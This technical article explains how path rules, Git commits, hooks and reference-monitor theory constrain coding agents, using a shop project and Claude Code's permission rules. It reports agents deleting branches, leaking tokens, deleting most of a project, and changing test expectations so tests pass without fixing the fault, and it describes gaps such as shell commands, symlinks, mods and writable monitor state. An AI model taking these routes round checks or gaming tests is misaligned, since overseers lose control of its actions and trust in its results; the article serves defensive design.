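# File permissions, automatic Git commits and hooks for overseeing coding agents

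## How a coding agent acts on files, and what oversight can do

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. A person describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent opens and edits files, runs programs and reads the output until it has an answer. Well-known examples are Claude Code (from the AI company Anthropic), OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The agent changes the project directly on a real machine, without a person copying in the code as they would from a chatbot, and it sometimes works for hours with nobody watching.

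A coding agent's mistakes affect the same machine it works on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log in which one agent deleted branches on a remote server after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and another tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

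Three ordinary tools help people monitor and restrict a coding agent. A path rule allows access to a file, denies it or requires a person's approval, depending on the file's path. An automatic commit saves the state of the project in Git, the standard version-control system, after the agent changes something. A hook runs a check at a set moment, such as just before a command starts or just after it ends. How useful each tool is depends on how the agent accesses files.

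### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. A structured request in that text, such as "edit this file" or "run this command", is a tool call. The program around the model, called the harness, checks each tool call against its rules and carries out the ones they allow. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

Suppose an online shop's code has a failing test for its shopping cart, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The harness sends the model the request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call to run the tests. The harness runs them and sends back the output, which shows one failure. The model then calls a tool to read the test and the cart code, and the harness returns their text. The model makes further tool calls to edit the code and rerun the tests. Once the tests pass, the model replies in plain words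 with no tool call, which ends the loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a very similar repair in four turns, where a turn is one round trip between the model and the harness. Larger jobs take dozens of calls, and unless the user caps turns or spending, the loop ends only when the model gives its final answer.

A coding agent's whole loop can fit in 18 lines of code, as it does in Ark, a bare-bones agent that Marco Tulio Valente built for teaching and research and describes in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026). The model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to assemble the relevant history and send it again every time. When that history outgrows the available space in a long session, Claude Code condenses it into a summary. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, instructions from early in the conversation can then get lost.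 An instruction typed into the conversation, such as "Don't touch the saved test outputs", may therefore be lost too.

Rules in the harness apply before a tool call changes anything on disk. Each call has to pass through the harness, which can run it, refuse it, or stop and ask the user. If the harness refuses, the refusal goes back to the model as the result of the call, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

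### File tools and the shell tool

File tools are the harness's built-in tools for reading, writing or searching files. In Claude Code, they include Read, Edit and Write. The model supplies a path and the harness's own code opens the file, which makes each operation easy to check.

The shell tool runs command lines, so it can start any program on the machine, with the user's own privileges. Anthropic's documentation describes the scope as "any command you could run", which includes build tools, package managers, system utilities and any script the agent has just written. The harness has the text of the command before it runs and the output afterwards. While the program is running, it opens files directly through the operating system, without involving the harness.

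*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs `cargo build`, the routine build command for Rust programs, in a project that depends on a malicious package. The package's build script reads the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) and modifies the user's shell settings. Anyone asked to approve the command would have seen an ordinary build. Even without an attacker, a command can affect files in ways its text doesn't show. Running the shop's tests takes one short command, but the test program may load hundreds of files, write temporary ones and open a database. Zhong and colleagues point out that policies on file tools don't apply to any of this, because the harness didn't implement the program that reads and writes the files.

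Ark comes close to working without a shell. Its model can list files, read them, search them, run the tests and propose a patch, and with those five actions it solved 8 of 10 small maintenance tasks. But running the tests still means executing whatever code the project contains. Some recent designs give the model only a shell, so oversight that covers only file tools misses what agents routinely do through the shell.

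### What Git keeps

Several of the mechanisms use Git, and a few Git terms recur throughout. A repository is a project directory together with its saved history, which Git stores in a hidden subdirectory. A commit is one saved state in that history, with an author, a date and a message. A branch is a named line of commits that allows experimental work without changing the main version. A diff lists the lines that differ between two states.

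Git tracks only the files that someone has added to it. A `.gitignore` file lists patterns for files that Git should ignore, typically build output, bulky data and anything with passwords in it. Zhong and colleagues observe that the ignored files are often the sensitive ones. Git also doesn't track files outside the repository, and it can't restore an uncommitted edit that has been overwritten. A developer can therefore quickly restore last week's cart code, but can't recover a deleted customer database that Git ignores unless there is a backup somewhere else.

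### Restricting, recording and reversing

Controlling a coding agent involves at least three jobs: restricting an action before it happens, recording it, and reversing it. Zhong and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions when they say a filesystem should gate accesses, show their effects and undo changes. Claude Code has a separate mechanism for each job, which shows how one can exist without the others.

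According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, deny rules block matching actions in every mode, including the one that skips approval prompts. But they don't save earlier versions of files or record the actions they let through.

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session, with every message, tool use and result, to a plain text file on the user's disk. If the agent deletes a directory, the transcript will probably show the command that did it, but saving the command doesn't restore the directory. The transcript also may not list the files a command changed, because it contains only the command and its output.

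Checkpoints let the user undo an agent's edits, but they don't prevent bad ones. Claude Code saves a file's contents before the agent edits it, and the user can restore them by pressing a key twice. Checkpoints cover only files, so they can't undo a request that has already reached a remote database or a deployment that has gone live.

Whether oversight should mainly restrict, record or reverse an agent's actions depends on the kind of damage. When an agent reads a password, restriction matters most, because no file changes that could be reversed, and a record only helps someone work out which password to replace. For ordinary edits to source code, reversal matters more than restriction. The agent has to edit something, nobody can list the wrong edits in advance, and a wrong edit does little harm if the old version can be restored quickly. Claude Code's automated approval allows edits inside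 the project without review because, according to Anthropic, version control makes them reviewable. That's a fair argument for tracked files, but it fails for an ignored database in the same directory, because Git has neither a diff nor an old copy of it.

### Why asking a person did not settle it

The obvious safeguard is to have a person approve each action. Claude Code at first allowed reads but required approval for writes, shell commands and network access, on the reasonable assumption that developers can judge a command when they see one. Within weeks, users developed approval fatigue, the habit of clicking through requests without much thought. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports telemetry showing that users approved roughly 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

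A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most requests are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve those too. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. This gap suggests that users may review permission requests less carefully than plans, though they can also reject a plan because they'd rather build the thing differently.

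In one experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The result calls for caution because Anthropic published it to explain why it was making automated approval the default, and because the testers were not working on their own projects and so had little to lose. People guarding their own files may well do better, but the refusal rate would have to rise a great deal before permission prompts became a dependable safeguard.

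Independent surveys are consistent with this, though they rely on people's descriptions of their own behaviour. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 107 more about permissions. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

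Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't seem to be more careful when approving the agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully review most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

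Approval prompts have a problem besides fatigue. Zhong and colleagues note that a prompt shows a command rather than its effects on files. A developer who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever that script contains, and reading the request more carefully won't reveal the contents. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that developers who habitually inspect diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action unexamined, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to look at.

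Experienced users use automatic approval about twice as often as new users, according to Anthropic, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. In the survey behind *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in, 11 of 21 experienced users likewise preferred check-ins at key milestones to constant interruption. This is sensible for someone at the keyboard who can tell when things are going wrong, but it helps little with a run that lasts all night. Vendors have responded with automated approval, now the starting mode for Claude Code in the terminal, and with sandboxes, which are operating-system restrictions on what a process can reach.

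The other option is to set rules in advance, but those rules have to decide whether an action is allowed rather than leave the decision to a person later. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that the participants wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than approval action by action. The participants had mostly chosen "ask" as their rule, which returned the decision to the same tired person, and a human explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

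Developers seem to want more than better prompts. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. These properties correspond closely to restricting, recording and reversing. Only 20% of respondents said they log or audit what their agents do.

### The shop project

The online shop with the failing cart test will serve as the running example. Its files look like this:

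```
shop/
  src/                  program code, including the cart
  tests/                automated tests
    golden/             saved correct outputs for comparison
  .github/workflows/    scripts that GitHub runs automatically
  .env                  passwords and keys
  data/orders.db        customer orders (Git ignores this file)
```

The agent must make the cart test pass by repairing the fault. It may write to `src/` and `tests/`, but not to `tests/golden/`. It may not read `.env`. It may commit only after the tests pass.

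The exception for `tests/golden/` exists because some tests compare the program's output with a saved correct answer, and an agent can quickly make a failing test pass by changing that answer. The misuse reports collected by Zhong and colleagues include cases where agents changed what a test expected and didn't fix the fault. Git could restore the saved answers if someone noticed the change.

There is no such second chance with `.env`, and the agent can reach it without the file tools, because every program the agent starts runs as the user and can open whatever the user can open. The condition on commits concerns the order of events rather than paths, so something has to run the tests, wait for the result and hold back the commit if they fail. The agent has no permission to write to the two remaining items, the workflow scripts and the orders database. Git can restore a workflow script,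 but it can't undo what the script did on GitHub's servers if it ran in the meantime. Git has no copy of the orders database, and a test run may open it without the agent ever naming it.

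## What makes an enforcement mechanism reliable

A developer could put the shop project's restrictions in the agent's instructions, the harness's settings, a hook or the operating system, but some of these are much more reliable than others. Computer security has had standards for comparing such mechanisms since the 1970s, when the concern was people sharing one large computer.

### The reference monitor

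The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine at once and run their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that one of those people might be hostile and proposed a reference monitor as the defence. A reference monitor compares every attempt to use a file, device or program with a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it:

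- The check must always run. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof, so that the programs it checks can't alter it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed on all three counts. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. Treating the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely. Several attempts to break in had also succeeded.

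Coding agents have a similar gap between their file tools and the shell. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that checks applied to individual tools, so the shell could carry out a write that the file tool had refused.

A record with no violations is weak evidence that a check is reliable. Anderson pointed out that when experts try to break into a system and fail, its security is still unknown, since they may have missed a flaw. Likewise, an agent that leaves `tests/golden/` alone for fifty sessions may have had no reason to touch it.

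### Defaults and privileges

Three of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) matter most for coding agents. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, which is also Anderson's first requirement.

Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The shop's developer could list the directories that the agent may write to, or the ones that it may not. If the developer leaves a directory off the list of permitted ones, the agent gets a refusal and somebody notices. If the developer leaves `.github/workflows/` off the list of forbidden ones, the agent can write there and nothing draws attention to the mistake. A similar choice arises when a check crashes. A mechanism that blocks the action fails closed, and one that lets it proceed fails open.

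Least privilege means giving each program only the access it needs for its job. Repairing the cart requires write access to two directories, but a shell command normally runs with all of the developer's permissions. Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) says that least privilege became a staple of security practice, while complete mediation "failed to thrive".

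These standards matter for protecting `.env` even when the agent is trying to help, because a coding agent often tries another route after a refusal and may act on text that an attacker wrote. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished protection from features that only prevent mistakes, and they wouldn't count such features as security. Mistake prevention is a poor basis for protecting `.env`, but it is still useful for the shop's source code, which Git can restore.

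### A rule in the agent's instructions

Many projects keep standing instructions in a file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness includes in the model's prompt. The shop's file might contain the line "Never edit tests/golden/". Li and colleagues conclude that rules in the prompt meet none of Anderson's requirements.

An instruction not to edit certain files makes a forbidden edit less likely, but no check runs when the agent edits a file. The model may overlook the instruction or lose track of it in a long session. Programs that the agent starts don't receive the instruction, so a test program that can update its own saved outputs will do so regardless of it.

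The rule isn't tamper-proof either. The developer's instructions, file contents and command output all reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably distinguish which text has authority. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in something the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Verifying the rule is also infeasible, because it would require knowing how the model behaves with every possible text in its context.

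Instructions can't be the only protection for `.env`, but they are still worth writing because a model that usually follows them attempts fewer actions that another layer has to block.

A program outside the model can do better, because it can run on every access of a given kind and the developer can keep it where the agent has no write permission. The third requirement, that the program be small enough to test completely, is harder to meet. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that follows Anderson's framework and has a policy engine written in a language that supports mathematical proof. The monitor's guarantees still depend on the operating system's kernel, the tracing of system calls, a network proxy and several other parts. Together, these contain far more code than anyone could test completely, so in practice the third requirement is mainly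 useful for comparing how much code people have to trust in different mechanisms.

### What stopping an action can guarantee

Even a monitor that met all of Anderson's requirements couldn't enforce every rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits of monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule.

Such a monitor observes only one execution, or sequence of steps, so each execution must satisfy or violate the rule by itself. The monitor also cannot see later steps. It has to refuse a sequence that is unacceptable so far, even if a later step would correct it, because the program might stop before that step. It also has to refuse any violation within a finite number of steps. Schneider shows that any rule meeting these conditions is a safety property.

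A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, every execution that violates it has a finite opening part after which no continuation can repair the violation. If P(σ) means that execution σ satisfies the property, the definition is:

```
if P(σ) is false, then σ has a finite prefix σ′ such that
P(τ) is false for every execution τ that begins with σ′
```

"The agent never reads `.env`" is a safety property because once the agent has read the file, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

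Not every safety property can be enforced by a monitor, because the monitor must also be able to prevent the bad thing. Suppose the rule is that the shop's tests may never stay broken for more than ten minutes. This is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the agent, because the tests would stay broken as time passed. Schneider makes the same point about a limit on how many seconds a user can wait for a resource. If the limit counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by stopping execution.

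Rules about the flow of information are even harder to enforce. One example is the rule that nothing in `.env` may influence what leaves the machine. Whether an outgoing message breaks this rule depends partly on what the message would have been if a password in the file were different. The monitor can't observe other possible executions, so Schneider's result rules out enforcing exactly this policy.

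Monitors enforce a stricter rule. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending any message after reading any file, which prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages. Tether is more selective. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved from the first to the second, even if the written text had nothing to do with the first file. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing a leak.

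Schneider's monitors terminate the program, whereas a harness usually refuses one call and lets the agent continue. Notifying the program of a refusal is more convenient, but according to Schneider it doesn't make more policies enforceable. Several monitors can work together, with an action going ahead only if all of them allow it, so a developer can have one mechanism protect `.env` and another check commits.

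### Tests before a commit

To enforce the shop's rule on commits, the monitor has to remember earlier events. The rule should be "no commit unless the tests have passed since the last edit", because a pass from before that edit is weak evidence about the current code. Schneider represents such rules as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, and each event moves it to a state if a transition is permitted. Otherwise, the monitor refuses the event.

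Two states are enough here. The automaton starts in "untested":

| Current state | Edit | Tests pass | Tests fail | Commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | Untested | Tested | Untested | Refuse |
| Tested | Untested | Tested | Tested | Allow, remain tested |

The automaton starts in "untested" as a fail-safe default. If tests fail in the "tested" state, it stays there, because the rule as worded still counts an earlier pass if nobody has edited anything since. A developer who worries about tests that pass only some of the time could make a failure return the automaton to "untested".

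Suppose the agent repairs the cart, runs the tests and then tidies up the code:

| Event | Result | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | One test fails | Untested |
| Edit the cart code | Allowed | Untested |
| Run the tests | All pass | Tested |
| Tidy up the cart code | Allowed | Untested |
| Commit | Refused | Untested |
| Run the tests | All pass | Tested |
| Commit | Allowed | Tested |

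The two commit commands can be identical, so a check of the command's text alone can't distinguish them. A check that records only whether the tests have passed at some point in the session would wrongly allow the first commit.

The automaton is simple, but the events can be hard to define. Schneider warns that a rule about sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one. In the shop, "edit" has to include changes made by a code formatter or any other program the agent starts, as well as changes made through the file tools. "Commit" has to include commits made inside a script. If the monitor misses an edit, it stays in the "tested" state and allows a commit of untested code.

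*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that enforces agents' rules in the operating system, includes a version of this rule for a project in the Go programming language. That version kills an attempted commit unless the Go tests have finished successfully since the last write to a Go source file. The tests have to succeed because otherwise a run that crashed would count. But if the shop copied this rule with its own source files in place of the Go ones, a change to a saved answer in `tests/golden/` wouldn't count as an edit. The agent could run the tests, change the answer and commit.

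Anderson's second requirement applies to the automaton's memory as well as its code. If the harness records "tested" in a file that the agent can write, the agent can change the state without running any tests. Schneider therefore requires that the monitored program can't write the automaton's state or transitions.

### Rules about what must eventually happen

No monitor of Schneider's kind can enforce the rule "The agent eventually runs the tests", even though it sounds much like the rule on commits. However long the agent goes without running the tests, it could still run them next, so the monitor can never establish that the agent has broken the rule.

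This is a liveness property. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), define it by the condition that any finite execution can continue in a way that satisfies the property:

```
for every finite execution σ, there is an execution τ
that begins with σ and for which P(τ) is true
```

A deadline can turn the requirement into a safety property. If the harness treats the end of a session as an event, the rule can be "no end of session before the tests have run". An attempt to finish earlier is then a definite violation. The automaton is even simpler than the one for commits. It starts in "not run", moves to "run" when the tests run, and permits the session to end only from "run". Some harnesses can apply such a rule through a hook that runs when the agent is about to finish.

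The new rule is weaker than the old one. It prevents the agent from finishing normally without running the tests, but the agent could keep editing forever. It also depends on the hook controlling how the run ends, and no hook can prevent a power cut or stop the developer from closing the laptop. Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce, in which a monitor stops a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except delivering the goods, but can't stop the seller from doing nothing.

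The harness could set an earlier deadline by counting steps. For example, it could allow twenty tool calls after an edit and then refuse everything except a test run. The agent would then have to run the tests or stop making progress. Twenty is arbitrary, and a low limit would interrupt large changes that can't pass the tests until several files are ready.

### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues found that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than allow an action or halt the program. Their edit automata can also suppress an action, so that it has no outside effect, and insert actions the program didn't request.

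Suppose the shop's project may change only in batches of edits that pass the tests. After the first edit, the batch is invalid until the tests pass. A monitor that can only stop the agent would have to refuse that edit, because the agent might do nothing more. An edit automaton can hold the edit back while reporting to the agent that the edit succeeded. Once the tests pass, it releases the whole batch, much as a database makes a transaction's changes visible together. If the tests never pass, the project stays unchanged.

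The tests have to run against the edits the monitor is holding. Copy-on-write staging makes this possible by keeping those edits in a separate layer, so the original files stay intact until someone accepts the edits.

Inserting actions is useful for the rule on commits. When the agent tries to commit untested code, the harness can run the tests itself and let the commit through if they pass. This works even if the agent forgets to run the tests or would misreport the result.

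In theory, if every session eventually ends, an edit automaton can enforce any property that a program can decide and that holds when the agent does nothing. In the extreme case, the monitor holds back every action until the session ends, then checks the whole sequence.

A monitor can't always pretend to perform an action and decide later whether to allow it. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of sending an email and waiting for a reply, which will come only if the email is really sent. In the shop, a push to GitHub may start workflow scripts whose results the agent needs before it can continue, so the monitor has to allow or refuse the push when the agent attempts it. The monitor also can't insert some actions, such as one that requires a secret key it doesn't have.

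### What projects ask of their agents

Zheng and colleagues examined how often real projects need each kind of check. They collected 84 instruction files from 64 popular GitHub repositories in May 2026 and divided them into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 (64%) were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest described the project.

| What a check needs | Share of policies | Example |
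|---|---|---|
| No system event or file can settle it, because the policy concerns reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One command, file access or network connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| The history of earlier events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

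Language models did nearly all the labelling. One set of agents extracted and labelled the statements, a script confirmed that the extracts matched the files, and separate Claude and Codex agents cross-checked the results. Human annotators reviewed a sample of 100 statements, less than 5% of the total, and judged the labels correct.

That is reasonable evidence that the labels are mostly right, but much weaker evidence about the smaller categories. If the sample had the same mix as the whole, only about ten of its statements were policies that need history. Even if the models had mislabelled a fifth of that category, they would have had roughly a one in ten chance of getting all ten right. The researchers also favoured recent AI-agent projects, whose developers may write more rules for agents than others do. The percentages are best taken as rough proportions.

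Even so, the survey suggests that no single check covers what developers ask for. The 17% in the first row must stay in the instructions or be reviewed by a person or another model. The shop's requirement that the agent repair the fault, and not merely make the test pass, is of this kind. A check on file contents, often by a linter (a program that looks for forbidden patterns in code), can enforce many of the 38%. Policies that need history are the smallest group, but 81% of the repositories had at least one.

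Some of those policies are worded as promises about the future. "Update docs when behavior changes" sets no deadline, so it doesn't specify when a monitor should act. A commit can serve as the deadline. For example, one project requires the agent to rerun a code generator after changing a data schema. Zheng and colleagues' version of this rule checks at the next commit whether the generator has run since the change, and reminds the agent if it hasn't.

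Most policies also leave out information that a check would need. Of the 1,127 policies that concern file contents or system events, a check could enforce only 26.4% as written. Another 64.2% depend on knowledge of the project, such as which files count as upstream source code, and 9.4% depend on the current task, such as whether the user has approved a new dependency.

The shortage is worse for rules about actions than it is overall. Content policies are the most self-contained type, at 42%, and the survey's figures imply that they make up nearly three quarters of all policies enforceable as written. That leaves about 80 enforceable policies among the 607 that concern commands, file accesses, connections or their order. Of the policies that need a history of earlier actions, 95% also depend on the project or the task.

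Someone therefore has to turn most rules into exact paths and commands before a program can enforce them. Zheng and colleagues have the agent do this, since it has already read the project, but prevent it from weakening rules that someone else set. A developer can also do it by hand. For the shop, the developer would name the command that runs the tests and decide whether running only the cart test is enough to allow a commit.

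## Path rules that decide which files an agent may write

A path rule turns an instruction such as "Never edit tests/golden/" into a check the harness can run. Each rule combines a tool, a file path pattern and one of three outcomes: allow, ask or deny. Claude Code is a good example because Anthropic documents its rules in detail.

### Writing a rule

A path rule in Claude Code has the form `Tool(pattern)`. For example, `Edit(/src/**)` in the list of allow rules permits changes to anything in the project's `src/` directory. An Edit rule covers all the built-in tools that change files, including the Write tool, which creates new ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Code accepts a rule such as `Write(tests/golden/**)` but never matches an edit against it, so adding that rule to the deny list doesn't protect the files. A deny rule for Read also stops the Edit and Write tools from changing the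 file.

The patterns are globs and follow the syntax of `.gitignore` files. `*` matches any text within one file or directory name, while `**` also matches across directories. So `/src/*.js` matches `src/cart.js` but not `src/cart/total.js`, and `/src/**` matches both. A bare file name such as `.env` matches at any depth.

Every pattern also has an anchor, which is the directory where matching begins. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* distinguishes four kinds:

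| Pattern begins with | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `//` | The root of the filesystem | `Read(//etc/**)` |
| `~/` | The user's home directory | `Read(~/.ssh/**)` |
| `/` | A directory that depends on which settings file holds the rule | `Edit(/src/**)` |
| `./` or a plain name | The current directory | `Read(.env)` |

The single slash is easy to misread because it means the filesystem root almost everywhere else on a Unix system. In a project's shared settings, `/src/**` starts from the directory where the developer launched the session. In the developer's personal settings, it starts from `~/.claude`, where those settings are stored. A personal rule `Read(/secrets/**)` therefore protects `~/.claude/secrets` but not the `secrets/` directory in any project.

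Some patterns match more widely in a deny or ask rule than in an allow rule. `Edit(src/**)` covers only the top-level `src/` directory in an allow rule, but in a deny or ask rule it covers every directory called `src` below the current one. Either way, the agent gets less access than it would under the other reading. If the shop later copies somebody else's library into `vendor/`, permission to edit `src/` won't extend to `vendor/src/`.

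### Which rule wins

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. More specific rules get no priority, so if one rule denies `/tests/golden/**` and another allows `/tests/golden/receipt.txt`, Claude Code refuses to edit `receipt.txt`.

The rules can come from five sources: managed settings that an administrator installs for a whole organisation, rules that a developer passes on the command line, a local file for one person's work on one project, a project file that the team shares through Git, and a user file for all of one person's projects. For most settings, sources earlier in this list override later ones. Permission rules merge instead, according to Anthropic, and Claude Code applies the same order of deny, ask and allow to the combined set. A deny rule from either the developer or the project therefore blocks something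 the other allows. An administrator can avoid this merging with a managed file that Anthropic describes, which makes Claude Code ignore the permission rules from every other source.

Because the project file is part of the repository, a stranger's repository could include rules that grant an agent wide access. Claude Code therefore ignores a project's allow rules until the developer has accepted a trust dialog for that folder. Deny and ask rules apply immediately, since they only restrict what the agent can do. Unattended runs never show the dialog, so the allow rules have no effect there unless the developer has already trusted the folder.

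Claude Code can load mods, which are extensions that run their own code and can answer permission checks. Anthropic says a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no managed settings and no login from a Team or Enterprise plan. An individual developer's deny rule therefore blocks a call only if no installed mod approves it.

### The shop project's rules

Suppose `npm test` runs the shop's tests. The project's `.claude/settings.json` could contain:

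```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Edit(/src/**)",
      "Edit(/tests/**)",
      "Bash(npm test)"
    ],
    "deny": [
      "Read(.env)",
      "Edit(/tests/golden/**)",
      "Edit(/.github/**)",
      "Edit(/data/**)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The rule on commits is missing because it doesn't concern paths.

The permission mode determines what happens when no rule matches. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses any call that would otherwise need a person's approval. In auto mode, it approves most edits inside the project and sends other risky actions to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks them. The table assumes the session starts in `shop/` with the sandbox off.

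| Attempted action | `dontAsk` mode | Auto mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit `src/cart.js` | Allow | Allow | `Edit(/src/**)` matches |
| Create `src/cart/discount.js` | Allow | Allow | The pattern also covers files that don't exist yet |
| Edit `tests/cart.test.js` | Allow | Allow | `Edit(/tests/**)` matches |
| Edit `tests/golden/receipt.txt` | Refuse | Refuse | An allow and a deny rule both match, and deny comes first |
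| Read `.env` with the file tool | Refuse | Refuse | `Read(.env)` matches |
| Edit `README.md` | Refuse | Allow | No rule matches, so the mode decides |
| Edit `.github/workflows/deploy.yml` | Refuse | Refuse | `Edit(/.github/**)` matches |
| Edit `.claude/settings.json` | Refuse | Classifier decides | Claude Code protects its own settings |
| Edit `~/notes/todo.txt` | Refuse | Classifier decides | The file is outside the project and no rule matches |
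| Edit `src/samples/receipt.txt`, where `src/samples` is a link to `tests/golden` | Refuse | Refuse | The deny rule matches the file's real location |
| Rename `tests/new.txt` to `tests/golden/receipt.txt` with the shell command `mv` | Refuse | Refuse if the deny rule applies to `mv`, otherwise classifier decides | No rule allows `mv` |
| Run `npm test`, which rewrites `tests/golden/receipt.txt` | Allow | Allow | The command has permission, and the file rules don't cover what the test program does |

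Claude Code has no file tool for renaming, so the agent has to use the shell. Anthropic says the file rules also apply to shell commands that Claude Code recognises, and gives `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `sed` and `tee` as examples. It doesn't say whether `mv` is one of them, so the table's entry for auto mode is uncertain. Any harness that checks renames has to check both the old and new paths, because a rename removes a file from one path and puts it at another, possibly overwriting what was there.

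### Allowed paths and forbidden paths

The row for `README.md` shows that the same settings file can have different effects in different modes. In `dontAsk` mode, the agent may edit only what the allow rules list. In auto mode, Claude Code approves any edit in the project that no rule forbids, except edits to a set of protected files, so the two Edit rules in the allow list change nothing. If the developer had written only those two rules and tested them in `dontAsk` mode, a later switch to auto mode would have let the agent edit the workflow scripts without any warning. The deny rules for `.github/` and `data/` keep the restrictions in place in both modes, even though they look redundant.

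A list of allowed paths fails more safely, but it can stop useful work. The cart repair might need a change to a file outside `src/` and `tests/`, and at night nobody is there to permit it. Some people respond to restrictions by removing them. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who switched off deletion protection so that the agent could clear away duplicate files. The agent then deleted 90% of the project. They also found agents that used broad write access to overwrite credential files and change an editor's security settings.

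Zhong and colleagues conclude that rules written in advance don't suit agents, whose needs change with the task. This is convincing for the files an agent should be able to edit, which nobody can predict exactly, but less so for the files it should stay away from, since the reasons for protecting `.env` are the same whatever the task. A narrow repair like the shop's can reasonably use a list of allowed paths. For open-ended work, it makes more sense to block writes to the files that Git can't restore or that control other programs, and to rely on Git to undo bad changes to the rest.

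### Why links have to be resolved first

A symbolic link is a file that contains the path of another file or directory. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens the target. If `src/samples` links to `tests/golden`, then `src/samples/receipt.txt` and `tests/golden/receipt.txt` are two paths to the same file. A harness that compared only the requested path with its rules would allow an edit to `src/samples/receipt.txt` because that path is in `src/`.

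The harness therefore has to check on disk where a path leads before it applies the rules, because the path's text doesn't show which directories are links. Claude Code checks both the requested path and the path it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, whereas a deny rule applies if either does. An allow rule for a directory therefore doesn't cover files outside it that are reached through a link, and the file tools can't use a link to reach a denied file.

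If a path can't be resolved, for example because two links point to each other, the file tools refuse the operation. The Edit and Write tools also refuse to write to any path that is itself a link and direct the agent to the target.

Links can also change between the check and the edit. For example, another program might replace a directory with a link just after the harness has approved a path inside it. Claude Code therefore confirms, when it opens the file, that the path still leads to the approved location.

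The path in the rule may contain a link too. On macOS, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`. Before version 2.1.268, a deny rule for `//etc/**` didn't apply when the agent requested a file by its `/private/etc` path. The rule now covers both paths.

### Exceptions inside a forbidden directory

Suppose the shop's developer wants the agent to update the saved answers for the cart, in `tests/golden/cart/`, but no others. An allow rule for that directory has no effect, because Claude Code checks the deny rule for `tests/golden/` first.

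Claude Code allows limited exceptions within the deny list. A pattern that begins with `!` removes files from the patterns before it, so `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every file whose name ends in `.env` except `sample.env`. An exception can't cancel a rule from another settings file. It also doesn't help with the cart's answers, because it can't reopen part of a directory that a rule blocks as a whole. The developer would have to deny each of the other subdirectories by name, and any new subdirectory would start out unprotected.

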